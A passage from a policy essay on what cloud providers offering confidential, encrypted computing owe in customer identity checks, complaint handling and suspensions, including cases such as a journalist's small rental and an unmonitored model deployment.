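A journalist might rent one chip for an afternoon to transcribe interviews with people who could go to prison for talking to her. She chooses a confidential machine so that nobody at the cloud company can listen. If the law demands stricter identity checks for hidden workloads, she has to hand over her passport to get that protection. Her interviews are safe, but the check leaves a record that she used an encrypted machine on a particular day.

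The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that a light check can quickly become intrusive. A provider that wanted documentary proof that someone was American could not rely on a driver's licence, because foreigners can get those too. It would need something like a passport or a green card, and would probably keep a copy in case of an audit. The group wanted the rule to say which evidence was acceptable and to make providers destroy these documents promptly once they were no longer needed. For foreign customers, it wanted providers to keep less information, and to keep it for less than the proposed two years after an account closed.

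Those seem like sensible limits. An extra check is fair when it responds to something about the rental that could cause serious harm, such as its size or an unexplained owner, but not when the only reason is that the customer wants privacy. The journalist's afternoon on one chip is too small a rental to justify a passport check, with or without encryption.

Suspending a customer can also be unfair. A false complaint may do more damage when the provider can't see the workload, because looking at it can sometimes clear an innocent customer in ten minutes. If a competitor accuses a medical company of running a scam, a blind provider may be tempted to cut the company off to be safe, and patients could suffer. Unless the danger is immediate, the provider should phone the company first and give it a short time to answer.

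### How the case changes the duty

The size of an order matters for the same reasons that favour a threshold in customer vetting, because a large order can do more harm and thorough checks add little to its cost. Light checks on small orders will let some fraudsters through, but provided that someone reads the complaints, that seems better than identifying every customer.

It also matters whether the provider chose to be blind. A customer can run fully homomorphic encryption on an ordinary rented machine without the provider's help, and charging the provider for a risk it didn't create would be unfair. The provider can still know who the customer is and switch off the machine, so it should have the same basic duties as a provider that sells confidential machines, but the additional fee in the model should not apply.

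Among providers that chose to be blind, one that encrypts everything by default is in a better position than one that offers secrecy on request. If every customer has encryption, using it doesn't make a customer such as a journalist stand out. If customers have to ask for a hidden machine, staff may start to treat the request itself as suspicious. Lu notes that in January 2023 Amazon began automatically encrypting all new files in its main storage service, where customers had previously had to opt in. This didn't make Amazon blind, because it can hold the keys.

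A cloud company that trains AI models on its own machines cannot claim to be blind to that work. Heim and colleagues argue that it should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying the training as internal use.

The remaining question is whether anyone else can see the workload. Two customers might each rent 64 chips on confidential machines. One is a hosting firm that screens its users' requests with automated filters, bans people who break its rules and has staff who answer complaints. The other is a company that has downloaded a model with its safety training removed and runs it alone.

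The cloud company can reasonably leave most daily monitoring to the hosting firm, which is better placed to do it, but it should still find out whether that monitoring exists. It could forward a few real complaints and see how long the firm takes to deal with them. If the firm never bans anybody, or always moves banned users to a new account, the cloud company should stop relying on it.

The second customer may have a legitimate reason to run a model that nobody else monitors. It might be a security company testing hospitals' defences with a model that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks, or a law firm running a model alone so that no outsider can read its clients' secrets. But because nobody is monitoring this customer, the cloud company has a stronger reason to establish who it is and what it says it is doing, even though its order is no larger than the hosting firm's. The cloud company should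 also agree in advance on how quickly the customer must answer a serious complaint, because there is no hosting firm in between to investigate.
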